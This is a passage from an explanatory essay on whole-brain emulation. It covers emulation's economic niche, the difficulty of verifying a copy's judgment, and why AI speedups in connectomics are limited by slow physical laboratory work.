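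An emulation would therefore have to offer something that neither living people nor AI could provide at a lower price. A faithful copy of a particularly trusted person might do so, but the first emulations will probably not copy anyone in particular. Small errors in the copy could also matter a great deal, since drugs and lack of sleep can change a person's judgment while leaving most of the brain's wiring unchanged. Overseers would have to confirm, perhaps over months, that the copy still had the original's judgment before relying on it.

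AI could make emulation possible sooner. PATHFINDER has already reduced the work of proofreading, and Januszewski and Jain report that training on artificial neurons has made it faster and more accurate. More capable AI could also write better simulation software and choose more informative experiments. If AI made society much richer, a $100 billion scan would be easier to afford.

Schons expects large gains in some steps but doubts that they will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is physical. Suppose a project needs 12 years of analysis followed by 8 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 9.2. Even if the analysis were instantaneous, the 8 years of laboratory work would remain.

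Robots and more microscopes could shorten the laboratory work as well, so Schons's dates may be too late if AI keeps improving quickly. But tissue takes time to absorb chemicals, and animals take time to grow and learn. To check whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze as well as a living one does after a month, researchers would still have to wait a month for the living mouse. And if human emulation becomes affordable only because of advanced AI, it will arrive too late to guide that AI's early development.
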